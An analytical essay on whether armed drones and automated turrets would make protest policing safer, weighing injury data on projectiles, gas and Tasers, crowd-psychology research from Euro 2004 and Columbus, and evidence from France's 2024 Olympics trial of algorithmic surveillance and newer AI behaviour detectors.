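Suppose, with invented numbers, that police fire 10,000 foam rounds during a month of protests and hit 2,000 people. Most have a bruise and go home, but 100 go to hospital. Ten people lose an eye, which is one in 200 people hit, or one in 1,000 rounds fired. If a medical journal describes 40 of the hospital patients, including all ten who lost an eye, a reviewer relying on it will find that a quarter of the injured lost an eye.

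Reviews like these therefore make the typical injury look worse than it is and miss most of the people who were hurt. Haar and colleagues acknowledge that dramatic cases are more likely to be published, and that some injured people avoid hospitals because they fear arrest. They conclude that their data can't show how common these injuries are. *Kinetic Projectile Injuries Treated During Civil Protests in Los Angeles* (Pearl, Torbati and Geiderman, 2021) describes 14 patients who came to one hospital within 48 hours. Doctors can learn from such a series what injuries to expect, but it can't include people who treated their bruises at home.

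The denominator is even harder to find. Most countries don't require police to collect data on projectile injuries, and manufacturers don't have to keep records of them either. In the irritant review, 104,940 of the people come from three papers based on poison-centre and national databases, which give little detail about each case. Only 11 of its 41 studies reported injuries from public demonstrations, and others covered training exercises and accidents. The review's figure of 4% is the share of injuries that were severe, and therefore doesn't measure the risk of severe injury to a protester exposed to gas.

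Calculating an injury rate requires a record of every use of force, including those that hurt nobody. Nielsen, Munkholm and colleagues (2025), in *Injury rates following conducted electrical weapons and other less-lethal force modalities*, compared 19 articles that mostly drew on such police records. On average, weighted by number of incidents, pepper spray injured 20% of the people police used it on, electric-shock weapons such as the Taser 25%, and batons 30%. In the higher-quality articles, the average was only 6% for pepper spray but hardly changed for electric-shock weapons. Rates for electric-shock weapons ranged from zero to 76% in individual articles, some of which counted punctures from the barbs as injuries while others did not.

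Nielsen and colleagues excluded rubber bullets and other impact projectiles, and their data come from police encounters in general rather than protests. A company claiming that its turret injures fewer people per shot than officers do would therefore have no reliable figure for officers to compare against.

### Eye injuries in Chile

A review of the medical literature can miss many injuries, as the case of Chile shows. During nationwide protests that began in October 2019, security forces fired cartridges of "rubberized buckshot", each holding 12 pellets much denser than pure rubber. *Psychological Experiences of Ocular Trauma and Traumatic Dental Injury Victims* reports 460 severe eye injuries between October and December. The Chilean Society of Ophthalmology called the injuries an epidemic.

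The studies that INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights reviewed included 182 eye injuries from the Chilean pellets. The two counts may cover slightly different dates and causes, but the literature seems to have recorded fewer than half of the cases, even though the injuries were severe and doctors were paying close attention. The total doesn't give the risk per cartridge, but it shows that projectiles without a metal core can damage hundreds of eyes in a few months.

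### Protests against US immigration enforcement

Physicians for Human Rights' *Misuse of Crowd-Control Weapons in the United States* has the fullest recent American count, from a study the group carried out with the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley. Researchers verified 412 incidents of misuse at immigration-enforcement protests between June 2025 and May 2026, mainly from videos and photographs. In 119 of the incidents, people had visible injuries or said they were hurt, with 203 injuries in total, including head injuries and blindness.

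The researchers counted only clear misuse that they could verify, so these figures don't give a rate either. Video also can't show damage to the lungs or hearing. Journalists made up 43% of the people affected, probably in part because they were filming.

In 264 of the 412 incidents of misuse, officers used the weapon in a prohibited way, such as by firing at someone's head, firing from too close or releasing gas in an enclosed space. Engineers could program a machine to avoid at least some of these errors, which is a fairly strong argument for automation. The other 148 incidents counted as misuse because of who the officers used the weapon on, such as a child or a medic. To avoid those, a machine would have to recognize such people.

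*US citizen who lost eye at ‘No Kings’ demo sues Trump admin* (Rahman, 2026) describes a lawsuit by Tucker Collins, a student who lost his right eye in March 2026 while photographing a protest in Los Angeles. The suit alleges that Collins was standing 20 to 30 feet (six to nine metres) from a fence and threatening nobody. It says the projectile came from an FN 303, a compressed-air launcher whose manufacturer warns users not to aim at the head. If this is right, an officer either aimed at Collins's face or missed someone else, and it is hard to tell which. Better aim would have prevented a miss, but it would also have made a shot aimed at his face more likely to hit.

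### Range and aim

Projectiles are dangerous both at close range, where they hit hard enough to break bones or enter the body, and at long range, where they drift off target. A sponge round, for example, has a minimum range of 10 to 15 metres and a maximum of about 50. Officers struggle to judge these distances when people are running about, and INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights cite research showing that stress makes officers considerably less accurate. A machine could measure the distance with a laser and fire only within the permitted range.

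A distance sensor would also help with other weapons, because it could block shots fired from too close. Physicians for Human Rights' *U.S. Law Enforcement Escalates Use of Three Crowd-Control Weapons Against Immigration Protesters* reports that Border Patrol agents have fired "Muzzle Blast" rounds, which throw out a cloud of irritant powder, at people's faces from point-blank range. The wadding and powder injured people's faces, eyes and necks.

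A machine could also aim lower. Some manufacturers recommend aiming at the torso and others at the legs, but the injury data clearly support aiming at the legs. Rohini Haar, who led the 2017 review, said in KFF Health News' *In the Line of Fire* that "weapons are just as lethal as somebody wants them to be". Software that blocked every shot at a head would remove some of that discretion.

A machine can only aim at where it predicts a leg will be. A round that averages 80 metres per second takes half a second to travel 40 metres, and in that time someone can bend down to pick up a bag and put their head where their thigh was. The permitted range may also be wrong, in which case a machine that kept to it would still injure people. Haar and colleagues point out that nobody has properly validated the safe distances, which vary between weapons, countries and makers.

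A Taser's barbs can pierce an eye or even the skull, which better aim might prevent. INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights' *New Frontiers* also describes serious injuries from falls, and burns from sparks that ignited flammable vapour. Even a perfectly aimed shot could make someone fall down a flight of steps, and the sparks would be especially dangerous near someone holding a petrol bomb.

### A canister from 30 metres

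Dropping gas from above avoids firing a canister straight at someone's face, but the canister still has to land. Suppose a drone like those in Tirana hovers at 30 metres and releases a canister that weighs 0.2 kilograms. Without air resistance, its speed and energy on landing are:

speed = √(2 × 9.81 × 30) ≈ 24 metres per second

energy = 0.2 × 9.81 × 30 ≈ 59 joules

That is about 87 kilometres an hour. How badly it would hurt someone is less certain. INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights cite a 1977 US Army study that put the threshold for "extensive damage" to the body at about 120 joules, roughly twice the canister's energy. But the threshold isn't specific to the head, and it comes from tests with rubber balls about an inch wide. A hard metal rim concentrates the same energy on a much smaller area. Even a little energy can cause serious injury when the area is small enough. A single birdshot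 pellet leaves the gun with only about eight joules and can still blind someone.

The FAA uses a much lower figure for ordinary civilian drone flights over people. A drone heavier than 0.55 pounds may fly over an open-air gathering without special approval only if it can't cause a worse injury than a rigid object that transfers 11 foot-pounds (about 15 joules) of energy. The falling canister has about four times that energy. The FAA limit isn't specific to the head either. The science is even less settled for eyes, and *Risks and regulation of rubber scattershot in Switzerland* calls for eye specialists to work with ballistics and forensic experts to find out how much energy destroys sight.

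The calculation assumes the drone is stationary, but a drone moving at ten metres per second would add another ten joules. It also ignores drag, which would reduce the energy to very roughly 40 to 55 joules for a canister four centimetres wide and 12 long, depending on how it tumbled. Finally, it assumes a square hit that transfers all the energy, while a glancing blow would transfer less. The people who died in Iraq and Syria were hit by canisters fired from launchers, which can travel much faster. At 60 metres per second, the same canister would carry 360 joules, so those deaths don't show that a dropped canister is likely to kill.

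Designers could reduce the danger by fitting a small parachute or having the drone fly lower. From ten metres, the canister would land with about 20 joules, but at that height people could easily hit the drone with stones. Software could also check that nobody was underneath before the drop, though in a moving crowd someone may enter the area while the canister falls. The fall from 30 metres takes about two and a half seconds, long enough for someone to walk three metres or run ten or more.

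### Harm that good aim doesn't prevent

Accurate aim doesn't control where a cartridge scatters its pellets. Los Angeles police protocols call for officers to bounce scattershot rounds off the ground before they reach the crowd, according to Physicians for Human Rights. This makes the spread even harder to control, so a turret that hit the chosen patch of pavement every time would still have little control over where the pellets went next. Police could fix both problems by banning the ammunition and the practice, without buying a machine.

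The danger of gas depends on how much of it is in the air and how long people breathe it. Gas usually thins out in the open air but stays trapped indoors. *Exposure to the Riot Control Agent CS and Potential Health Effects* (Dimitroglou, Rachiotis and Hadjichristodoulou, 2015) reviewed 35 studies of CS, the most common tear gas, and linked its life-threatening and long-term effects to exposure in enclosed spaces.

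A canister that releases five grams of CS into a room of 50 cubic metres, about the size of a large bedroom, would put about 100 milligrams in each cubic metre of air if the gas spread evenly. According to estimates published by INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights, 140 milligrams per cubic metre can kill in ten minutes, and 11 can kill in an hour. One canister would therefore far exceed the one-hour level, and two would exceed the ten-minute level. These estimates look cautious, since the chapter that gives them also says that the dose that would kill half of the people exposed is at least 18 times higher than the ten-minute one. But a crowd includes people who are much frailer than average.

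A well-programmed drone could reduce this risk somewhat. Its software could block it from dropping gas near mapped doorways, underpasses and station entrances, and limit the number of canisters it drops. But it couldn't prevent the wind from carrying gas through an open window, or detect that a locked gate had trapped people in a courtyard. A drone that reloads on a nearby roof could also deliver a larger dose than an officer with a few canisters on a belt.

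People can also get hurt running away. INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights warn that the size of a water cannon alone can cause panic and a stampede. Gas can do the same. In October 2022, police in Malang, Indonesia, fired tear gas inside a football stadium, people rushed for the exits, and 135 died. The irritant review, whose search for studies ended earlier that year, counted far fewer deaths, 14 in all. A stadium has narrower exits than most marches, but a street with a police line at each end may not be much easier to leave. The accuracy of the drop hardly matters then, because the harm comes from how hundreds of people react to it.

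The same dose of irritant harms some people more than others. Children are at greater risk because they breathe faster than adults and have smaller bodies, and the injured in the irritant studies included babies as young as three months. Older people and people with asthma are also at greater risk. A camera 30 metres up may detect a pushchair, but neither software nor an officer can tell from that height who has asthma. Whoever authorizes gas over a mixed crowd has to assume that some of the people below are much more vulnerable than they look.

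## Whether force applied from a distance calms or inflames crowds

Even gas that injures nobody can make a protest more dangerous if it provokes peaceful marchers to fight the police. It can also end a fight, which is why police use it. The outcome depends partly on what people in the crowd think the police are doing and why. Using a drone could change what they think, and it could also change how readily police use force.

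### How a divided crowd becomes one group

Nineteenth-century writers such as Gustave Le Bon believed that people in a crowd lose their reason and catch one another's emotions like a disease. American psychologists revived the idea in the 1950s and 1960s as "de-individuation", the theory that anonymity in a group weakens self-restraint. Stott (2026), in *Crowd psychology and the politics of co‐production*, traces this view through decades of American riot-control manuals to a national training guide from 2016. A commander who believes any crowd can become a mob has a reason to disperse crowds early and little reason to worry about which people in them are exposed to gas.

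The main rival theory is the elaborated social identity model, which the psychologists Stephen Reicher, Clifford Stott and John Drury developed. It holds that people in crowds follow norms, which depend on the group they feel they belong to, and that police can change that group by how they treat people. Stott, Adang and colleagues (2006), in *Variability in the collective behaviour of England fans at Euro2004*, illustrate the model with the London poll tax riot of 1990, when a march against a new local tax ended in violence:

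1. At first, most demonstrators saw themselves as peaceful protesters and thought of the few who wanted to fight the police as different from them.
2. Some people sat down on the route. Police took the whole crowd for a threat and used force fairly indiscriminately.
3. Demonstrators now had something in common, because police had attacked them all. They began to see themselves as one group and the police as acting illegitimately.
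4. Fighting back came to seem justified. The people who had wanted a fight from the start no longer looked like outsiders, and others began to follow them.
5. The larger group felt strong enough to resist. Police took the resistance as proof that the whole crowd was hostile, and used more force.

The model predicts that force can cause a riot when police treat peaceful and violent people alike, but not that all force does. If police arrest a man for throwing bottles, the people who have been telling him to stop may well approve. If police use gas, it affects those people as well as him, no matter who releases it. A drone can make this worse by reaching the middle of a crowd, as in Tirana and Haryana. People in the middle may not even have seen the confrontation that the police are responding to, but they then share a grievance with the stone-throwers at the front.

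### Two police forces at Euro 2004

The best-known field evidence comes from Euro 2004, the European football championship in Portugal. Stott and the Dutch police researcher Otto Adang had already studied English fans at 34 matches in nine countries. They advised police to have officers in ordinary uniform talk to fans early on, and to direct any force at the people causing trouble. The PSP, which polices Portugal's cities, based its tournament plan on this advice. The GNR, which polices small towns and the countryside, relied more on visible riot squads.

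The researchers followed the crowds around every England match. They spoke to about 74 fans, collected 102 web questionnaires, and checked their account of events against video and interviews with police and officials.

Almost no collective disorder occurred in the cities where England played, despite several opportunities for it. On the night before the first match, 400 to 500 England fans, many of them drunk, spilled onto the road beside a Lisbon square. Police moved them back and detained a few, and some of the others threw things at the officers. A group of 15 to 30 fans then advanced on the police line, until another fan ran in front of them and shouted, "We're English, where's your pride?" The group stopped, and the police soon withdrew some officers.

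Nine days later about 75 Croatian fans walked into the same square, some with covered faces, and began collecting bottles. A few England fans discussed how to fight them, but another fan went to tell a police officer, and the Croatians left shortly afterwards. But police reported that a similar group assaulted England fans on an underground train about four hours later.

In Albufeira, a seaside resort policed by the GNR, England fans rioted on two nights. On the second, about 20 of them attacked a bar with chairs and tables. Officers charged the attackers with batons but also hit fans who had moved away. One man was calling the attackers idiots when an officer knocked him to the ground with a baton. After someone threw a plastic chair, police charged the whole crowd, and some of the people they scattered began to fight the police. Many fans still criticized the troublemakers, but the researchers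 saw nobody try to stop them, whereas fans in Lisbon had tried to stop troublemakers there.

The contrast fits the model well, but it doesn't show that police caused the riot, which began with an attack on a bar. The two places also differed in ways other than policing. Both Albufeira riots took place in the early hours on a strip of bars, and the researchers had less complete data from there. Two of the researchers had also helped design the approach they were judging.

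The British government offered its travel bans on more than 2,500 people as another explanation for the quiet tournament. The bans may well have helped, but they covered the whole country, so they can't explain why Albufeira was worse than Lisbon. Stott, Adang and colleagues (2008) combined systematic observations with a survey of fans in a companion study, *Tackling football hooliganism*, and attributed the calm "in large part" to the cities' less military style of policing.

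The Lisbon police could still use force, because large riot squads waited near the square, out of sight. A police force could likewise leave an armed drone on the roof while officers talked to people, instead of flying it over a march as a warning.

### Riot gear in virtual reality

Researchers can't randomly assign crowds to different kinds of police in the field, but they can in a simulation. *The effect of apparent Police power at demonstrations against right‐wing populism* (Becker, Hartwich and Radke, 2024) describes an experiment in which volunteers walked on a treadmill through a virtual city with about 150 other protesters. After three and a half minutes, a line of police blocked the street. Some participants saw officers in regular uniforms and others saw officers with helmets, shields and batons, but the police acted the same way in both versions.

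Participants then rated their reactions from 1 to 7. The table gives the averages for the two experiments, which had 155 and 97 participants.

| Reaction | First experiment: regular uniform | First experiment: riot gear | Second experiment: regular uniform | Second experiment: riot gear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police behaviour seemed legitimate | 4.90 | 4.02 | 3.89 | 2.57 |
| Anxiety | 2.88 | 3.80 | 2.87 | 3.73 |
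| Anger | 2.15 | 2.39 | 2.66 | 3.22 |
| Wish to resist the police | 2.90 | 2.61 | 3.60 | 4.26 |

Riot gear made the police seem less legitimate in both experiments, but it increased anger and the wish to resist only in the second. The small differences in the first could easily be chance. The researchers first asked whether people would have liked to break through the police line, but in the second experiment they also asked about milder acts, such as chanting at the police or signing a petition. The experiments therefore support the model's claim about legitimacy better than its claim about fighting.

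In the second experiment, riot gear affected people who had felt little attachment to the protest movement beforehand. The model would predict this, because those people have the most room to change sides, but 97 participants are too few to be confident in the finding. The participants were also mostly young Germans who knew that nobody could hit them.

These results complicate the argument for protecting officers. Enemark's example from Northern Ireland suggests that officers with better protective clothing use less force, yet the same clothing may make a crowd think worse of them. A drone protects its operator without visible armour. But if people know it carries gas, the drone is itself a visible weapon, and they might react to it as Becker's participants did to the batons.

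### When force does disperse a crowd

Gas hurts, and most people try to get away from it. Stott and colleagues accept that overwhelming, indiscriminate force may stop disorder in the short term, but expect it to make later conflict more likely. The Albufeira fans ran from the batons, but many turned to throw things as they went. Stott told Ohio State University's John Glenn College of Public Affairs that police who win such a confrontation restore order, but "they didn’t stop public disorder from occurring".

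Fear can also deter people. In a Canadian study that Becker and colleagues cite, participants said they would be less likely to resist arrest by an officer with a rifle. Becker's own participants felt more anxious when faced with riot gear, and on a real street some of them might have gone home because of it.

In a 2007 review, Christian Davenport reported that political scientists' studies have found that repression sometimes reduces later protest, sometimes increases it and sometimes makes no difference. Zachary Steinert-Threlkeld and colleagues suggested a reason in 2022, after using image-recognition software on pictures from Twitter to estimate daily violence and crowd sizes in 24 cities. Their results suggest that moderate state violence tends to bring out more people the next day, while severe violence keeps people at home. If so, less-lethal weapons may often be harsh enough to anger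 people but too mild to deter them. Police couldn't lawfully use harsher force just to deter them, because force must be necessary and proportionate to what the crowd is doing.

It is hard to establish cause in any of these studies, because police tend to use force on crowds that are already becoming violent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that police use gas at 20 of 100 marches. Fifteen of the 20 end in serious violence, compared with 8 of the other 80. Serious violence is then more than seven times as common at marches where police use gas, but if commanders used it only where people were already digging up paving stones, most of those 15 marches might have turned violent anyway.

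The opposite error is also possible. If police release gas when a crowd is tired and about to leave, they will credit the gas with clearing the square. Observers who record events minute by minute can tell whether the crowd threw stones before or after police released gas, which daily totals don't show. But they can't observe what the crowd would have done if police had waited.

### What Tasers did to police use of force

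The crowd's reaction would matter less if police with armed drones hardly ever used them. Supporters of the drones expect officers who are out of danger to be more patient, while EFF expects remote force to be too easy to use. Tasers offer a partial test of these predictions, because an officer with a Taser can stop someone from several metres away instead of grappling with them.

The strongest evidence comes from a randomized trial in the City of London, the capital's financial district. Between June 2016 and June 2017, researchers assigned an officer with a Taser to 400 police shifts and compared them with 400 shifts without one, according to the University of Cambridge. Officers dealt with 5,981 incidents during the trial.

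In *The “Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect”*, Ariel, Lawes and colleagues (2019) report that officers with Tasers used force 48% more often than officers on shifts without them. Colleagues without Tasers on the same shifts used force 19% more often, and the overall rate was 23% higher. "Force" includes handcuffing and holding someone. Officers rarely used the Tasers themselves, drawing them nine times in the year and shocking two people.

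Barak Ariel, the lead researcher, thinks that the sight of the Taser made suspects more aggressive, which psychologists call the weapons effect, and that officers then responded. Ariel points out that suspects' injuries and complaints didn't increase, which suggests that officers weren't starting the trouble. There were five complaints on Taser shifts and nine on the others.

The evidence for the increase in force is much stronger than the evidence for this explanation. Suspects assaulted officers six times on Taser shifts and three times on the others. The researchers describe this as a doubling, but a split at least that uneven would occur about half the time if each assault were equally likely on either kind of shift. Perhaps officers with a Taser, or with an armed colleague beside them, instead felt readier to step in and grab someone. Becker and colleagues also cite a review of many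 experiments which found that earlier research may have exaggerated the weapons effect.

If suspects start the aggression, an armed drone might provoke a crowd, but its pilot wouldn't be there to get hit and wouldn't need to fight back, though officers nearby might. If instead a weapon makes officers more willing to intervene, the pilot's safety could make the problem worse.

Results in Chicago were more mixed. In March 2010 the city's police began to issue about 400 Tasers to patrol officers, after mostly reserving them for sergeants and training officers. *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force* (Ba and Grogger, 2018) compares the change in patrol officers' use of force with the change among officers who had carried Tasers all along. Patrol officers' total use of force rose by about 10% at first, though the evidence for that rise is fairly weak. After a new round of training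 in late 2012, it was 14% lower than before the Tasers arrived.

The training may explain the reversal. By then the manufacturer's course covered medical risks and officers' personal liability for excessive force. But everyone had to retrain at about the same time, so Ba and Grogger had no untrained group for comparison.

The Tasers reduced the share of incidents in which Chicago's officers were injured, but the share in which civilians were injured hardly changed. There was also no clear evidence that officers fired their guns less. A small training exercise that Ba and Grogger describe was more encouraging for anyone who hopes less-lethal weapons will replace firearms. In it, 17 of 32 officers without Tasers used their guns against a potentially deadly attacker, compared with 7 of 32 who had Tasers as well as guns.

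### Fewer injuries per incident, more incidents

Many other studies conclude that Tasers reduce injuries. MacDonald, Kaminski and Smith (2009), in *The effect of less-lethal weapons on injuries in police use-of-force events*, analysed 24,380 cases from 12 American police departments. After they allowed for other differences between cases, the odds that a suspect was injured were 65% lower when officers used a shock weapon, and 69% lower when they used pepper spray.

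Such figures describe what happens once police have decided to use force. They don't count the times when an officer without a Taser would have kept talking. The Washington State Patrol recorded 269 uses of force in 2005, the year before it adopted Tasers, and 469 in 2007, the year after, according to figures that Ba and Grogger cite. Other things may have changed as well, but an increase like this can cancel out the benefit of a safer weapon. If police use force 23% more often, as in the City of London trial, injuries per incident have to fall by about 19% just to keep the total the same.

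What the new weapon replaces also matters. In *Less-Lethal Weapons and Civilian Injury in Police Use of Force Encounters*, Petersen, Koper and colleagues (2024) used 2,348 incidents from 17 American police agencies to estimate how often each type of weapon would hospitalize or kill someone in similar circumstances. Their estimates were 37% for police dogs, 16% for impact weapons such as batons and projectiles, 13% for shock weapons and 4% for chemical agents, mostly hand-held pepper spray. A shock weapon is therefore clearly safer than a dog, but more dangerous than pepper spray and much more dangerous than talking.

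### How distance changes the choice

Ba and Grogger explain an officer's choice of response by the drawbacks of each option. Talking takes time, and wrestling someone to the ground may injure the officer. Firing a gun may kill someone and lead to an investigation. A Taser can have the fewest drawbacks in situations that an officer would otherwise have handled with a gun, with bare hands or by talking. Some criminologists call it "lazy cop syndrome" when officers use Tasers too often in situations that call for talking.

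An armed drone would again change the incentives to wait or use force. Its operator can wait safely, as Enemark argues, but waiting still delays a commander who wants the road open by six, while releasing gas no longer puts an officer at risk. Supervision could make waiting more attractive again, for example if every release led to a review of the video.

Bourne (2015) argued in *Police Militarization Takes Off With Weaponized Drones* that remote weapons also set police apart from the public. This is an opinion, but it fits the crowd model, in which it is dangerous for a crowd to see the police as an opposing group.

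The Taser studies mostly concern encounters with one or two suspects, so they give little indication of how large any effect would be at a march. Ariel's proposed remedy, hiding Tasers from view, would also be harder to apply to drones, which are loud and visible in flight. Police could keep a drone in its dock until they needed it, but they would then have to give people time to react to its arrival before using gas.

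Public attitudes to police drones depend on what the drones are for. In a 2017 American survey by Mari Sakiyama and colleagues, people were more supportive of using drones to search for a missing person than for routine policing. But someone who approves of a rescue drone in a survey may feel differently underneath one that is dropping gas. The drones at Shambhu did not deter the farmers who tried to bring them down with kites, though those farmers would probably have resisted officers too.

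### A crowd with nobody to talk to

Another incident at Euro 2004 shows how much police can do by standing in the right place. After England lost to Portugal, a Portugal fan tried to take down an England flag in Lisbon. About ten England fans attacked him, a large group of Portugal fans retaliated, and the England fans fled into a café. Around 30 officers formed a line outside, facing the Portugal fans, with their batons put away.

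The police told the England fans to leave the area. The fans refused to go without protection, saying someone had threatened them with a knife. A few minutes later, unmarked police cars arrived and took them away. Ten minutes after that, some of them arrived at another café and sat quietly while other England fans sang with the Portuguese.

A drone could have filmed all this and ordered everyone to leave over its loudspeaker. But it couldn't have shielded the café, and an automatic announcement wouldn't have dealt with the knife. If police had treated the refusal as defiance and dropped gas, they would have driven the England fans out into the people who were attacking them.

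Some police forces assign officers to this kind of conversation. Sweden set up the first dialogue police unit in the 2000s. Its officers talk with protesters, solve practical problems and pass messages between them and the police, but don't enforce the law, according to Police Chief Magazine's *Leveraging Crowd Psychology to Prevent Violence*. Britain reconsidered its methods after Ian Tomlinson, a passer-by, died during the G20 protests in London in 2009. Police inspectors rejected the old crowd theory and recommended the social identity model, and forces later introduced liaison teams like the Swedish ones. Stott, Scothern and Gorringe (2013), in *Advances in liaison based public order policing in England*, studied the approach at six protests in two English cities.

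Police in Columbus, Ohio, adopted dialogue policing after the protests of 2020. According to Police Chief Magazine's *Dialogue to Drive Public Safety*, protesters there told independent reviewers that officers who walked among them in ordinary uniforms had calmed tensions. In *The Columbus Model*, Stott, Hassan and colleagues (2025) present the city as evidence that the approach can work in the United States, but also describe resistance to it among both police and protesters.

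The Columbus evidence is encouraging but can't isolate the effect of dialogue. A federal court had also restricted the police's use of force, so protesters may have been calmer because they faced less of it. The 2020 marches were also protests against the police, which makes conflict more likely whatever the officers do. And Stott, who helped develop the model, has worked closely with the Columbus police.

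Dialogue depends on protesters' trust, which police can lose. In *‘Don’t talk to them!’*, a study of police liaison teams at the COP26 climate summit in Glasgow, Gorringe, Rosie and colleagues (2024) note that protesters increasingly question these teams. In Columbus, the officers who talk to protesters also collect information for their commanders, which gives wary protesters a reason to stay silent.

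With a loudspeaker, a drone pilot can do the simplest part of an officer's job, which is to warn people that gas is coming, say why, and name the street that is open. Repeating the message in several languages would be easy. But people also need to answer, for instance to say that a police van is blocking that street. It would be hard to pick out one voice among 500 with a drone's microphone over the noise of the rotors. A phone line between the march's stewards and the pilot would probably work better, provided the pilot had time to listen and the authority to cancel the drop.

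Retreat is harder for a drone to imitate. Police officers can step back a few paces and take off their helmets to show the crowd that they expect less trouble. When a drone flies away, people can't tell whether it has finished or gone for more gas, as the drones in Tirana reportedly did. The pilot could announce that the drone wouldn't return, but people who had just been gassed might not believe it.

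The most complete remedy is to keep officers in the crowd who can talk to people and call the drone off. They would notice things the camera missed, such as a steward persuading the stone-throwers to stop. However, they would be within reach of the stones and the gas, so police would give up much of the safety that made the drone attractive.

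## Whether software can tell who may lawfully be targeted

An officer who sees a steward talk a man out of throwing a second stone knows that the man threw the first and has probably stopped. Software might detect the first throw from a few seconds of video, but before police use force, they also need to know whether he has stopped.

Detecting an act, such as throwing, punching or holding a gun, is a different task from judging whether force is necessary against the person who did it. Sinclair's case for autonomous devices assumes that software can do both at least as well as a patrol officer.

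### From a throw to a target

Police need to know more than whether someone threw something before they use force on that person. Suppose a woman at a march picks something up and throws it towards a police line, and a detector correctly reports "throwing". The object could be a glass bottle, or a smoking tear-gas canister that landed beside her children. She may have thrown it towards the police because the street was empty in that direction.

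| Question | What video may show | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| What did she intend? | The object and where it went | Whether she was attacking the police or protecting someone |
| Is more harm imminent? | A second bottle in her hand | Whether she means to throw it |
| Would something milder work? | Officers standing near her | Whether they are free to arrest her, or whether she heard a warning |
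| Who else might get hurt? | The people around her | Anyone hidden behind them |
| Has she stopped? | Empty hands, or walking away | Whether she is leaving or fetching another bottle |

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) expresses doubt that an autonomous weapon could tell someone who starts a fight from someone who fights back in self-defence. It also notes that protesters may carry helmets, gas masks or mock weapons as part of their message. Protesters may also carry gas masks simply because they expect the police to use gas.

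*Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots* (Colledanchise, 2021) describes a hypothetical police drone that searches an abandoned building, sees a woman shoot a man with a rifle, and fires a Taser at her. The drone correctly detects the shooting but does not recognize that the two are playing airsoft, a game with replica guns. People make this mistake too, and Colledanchise cites a case in which Swedish police shot dead a disabled man who was carrying a toy gun.

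Multimodal models, which can answer questions about video as well as text, might spot the children beside the canister, so software may well be able to do part of the second task. But some of the facts aren't in the video. To find out whether two officers were free to make an arrest, the software would need up-to-date information from police radio or a list of what each officer was doing.

### French software at the 2024 Olympics

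France has published an unusually detailed evaluation of software that monitors crowds. A 2023 law let police and transport operators run algorithms on live images from security cameras and drones until March 2025. The law allowed this only to protect large sporting, recreational or cultural events, so the trial didn't cover protests. The software could alert a member of staff but couldn't identify individuals or act by itself.

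The official evaluation, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), found that performance varied greatly by task. The table gives figures from the Paris police, the national railway SNCF and the Paris metro operator RATP.

| Task | User and period | Alerts | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd density | Paris police, Paralympics | 401 | 42 (10%) |
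| Crowd density | RATP, Olympics | 346 | 41 (12%) |
| Movement in the wrong direction | Paris police, Paralympics | 21 | 0 |
| Entry to a forbidden area | RATP, Olympics | 1,546 | 324 (21%) |
| Entry to a forbidden area | SNCF, six events | 893 | 233 (26%) |
| Abandoned objects | SNCF, six events | 629 | 423 (67%) |
| Abandoned objects | RATP, Olympics | 193 | 151 (78%) |
| Fire | Paris police, Paralympics | 7 | 3 (43%) |
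| Sudden crowd movement | Paris police, Paralympics | 2 | 0 |

The percentages are shares of alerts, so they don't measure how likely the software was to wrongly flag a particular person. Users rarely checked what the software had missed, and they adjusted the settings to keep the number of alerts down. RATP set the speed threshold for a "crowd movement" so high that it received no such alerts during the Olympics. At SNCF, the software had trouble telling a rush from people who happened to be walking the same way.

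The software did best at mostly geometric tasks, such as estimating crowd density or detecting that someone had crossed a line. It did very badly at detecting people who had fallen, partly because it couldn't distinguish them from people who had chosen to sit or lie down. In Cannes, it once mistook the pavement for a person on the ground.

Only Cannes tested gun detection. During the film festival, people set off alerts by stretching out an arm or scratching their nose, while the software missed some of the guns that police officers were carrying. It did better at the Christmas market, where staff had chosen lower cameras and better settings, and it spotted the weapons of soldiers on patrol. But it still mistook bag straps and pushchairs for guns. Officers who investigated one weapon alert at the market's funfair found a blunt katana that somebody had won at a stall.

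The Comité d'évaluation also separated errors from alerts that were technically correct but useless, such as one for a maintenance worker on the tracks. Of RATP's 1,569 correct alerts during the Olympics, staff passed only 14, fewer than 1%, to the control room. The committee attributes this partly to the many staff already on the spot, who could deal with problems themselves. Even so, a correct detection was weak evidence that anyone needed to intervene, let alone use force.

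### What France has done since

In 2025 the Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, reviewed the trial and found the results too limited to justify making the system permanent or dropping it, but saw reasons to extend the trial. Parliament had included an extension in a law on transport security, but the Constitutional Council struck it down in April 2025 because it had too little to do with the original bill. The lower house, the Assemblée nationale, then considered using the software at the 2030 Winter Games.

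Enthusiasm for the software doesn't seem to depend much on its results. Dumortier (2026) notes in *Les libertés à l'épreuve des JOP* that members of parliament and the evaluation committee both judged that it made no significant contribution to security at the 2024 Games. But some of the Paris police who used it also wanted it for public order, for example when a march suddenly changes direction, and RATP staff asked for a function to detect fights.

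*Contre les violences urbaines, la police française expérimente une IA* (Blanvillain, 2026) reported in October that French police were trying out AI to predict crowd movements and prevent riots. The same month, *Vidéosurveillance algorithmique* (Jusquiame, 2026) revealed that Toulouse had tested a controversial surveillance program. The latter article quotes a claim that the technology is ready to find a person from a photograph in real time, if the law ever allows it.

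### Newer detectors

The French software dates from 2024 and performed a few fixed tasks, so its errors are weak evidence of what the best systems can do now. Researchers have since published many detectors of violence and other unusual behaviour, though most still focus on recognising the act itself.

*Vi-SAFE* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds the people in a picture and then classifies their behaviour as violent or non-violent. The system would presumably also classify a man who pulls an attacker off his brother as violent.

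Other systems first describe the video in words. In *MoG-VLM* (2026), one model describes each frame and another classifies the description as normal or anomalous. The second model's instructions list fighting and weapons as signs of an anomaly, but also panic, fleeing, and people on the ground who need help. These criteria are sensible for alerting a security guard that something is wrong, but they would be terrible for choosing targets because they include the victims.

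What software flags as abnormal can depend heavily on who writes its instructions. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026) tested a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on surveillance footage. With one set of instructions, it caught 4% of the abnormal three-second clips, and all of its alerts were right. When the researchers added a list of the kinds of behaviour that counted as abnormal, it caught 53%, but only 81% of its alerts were right. Much stronger models now exist, so these figures are out of date, but a police force would still have to decide which behaviours to list.

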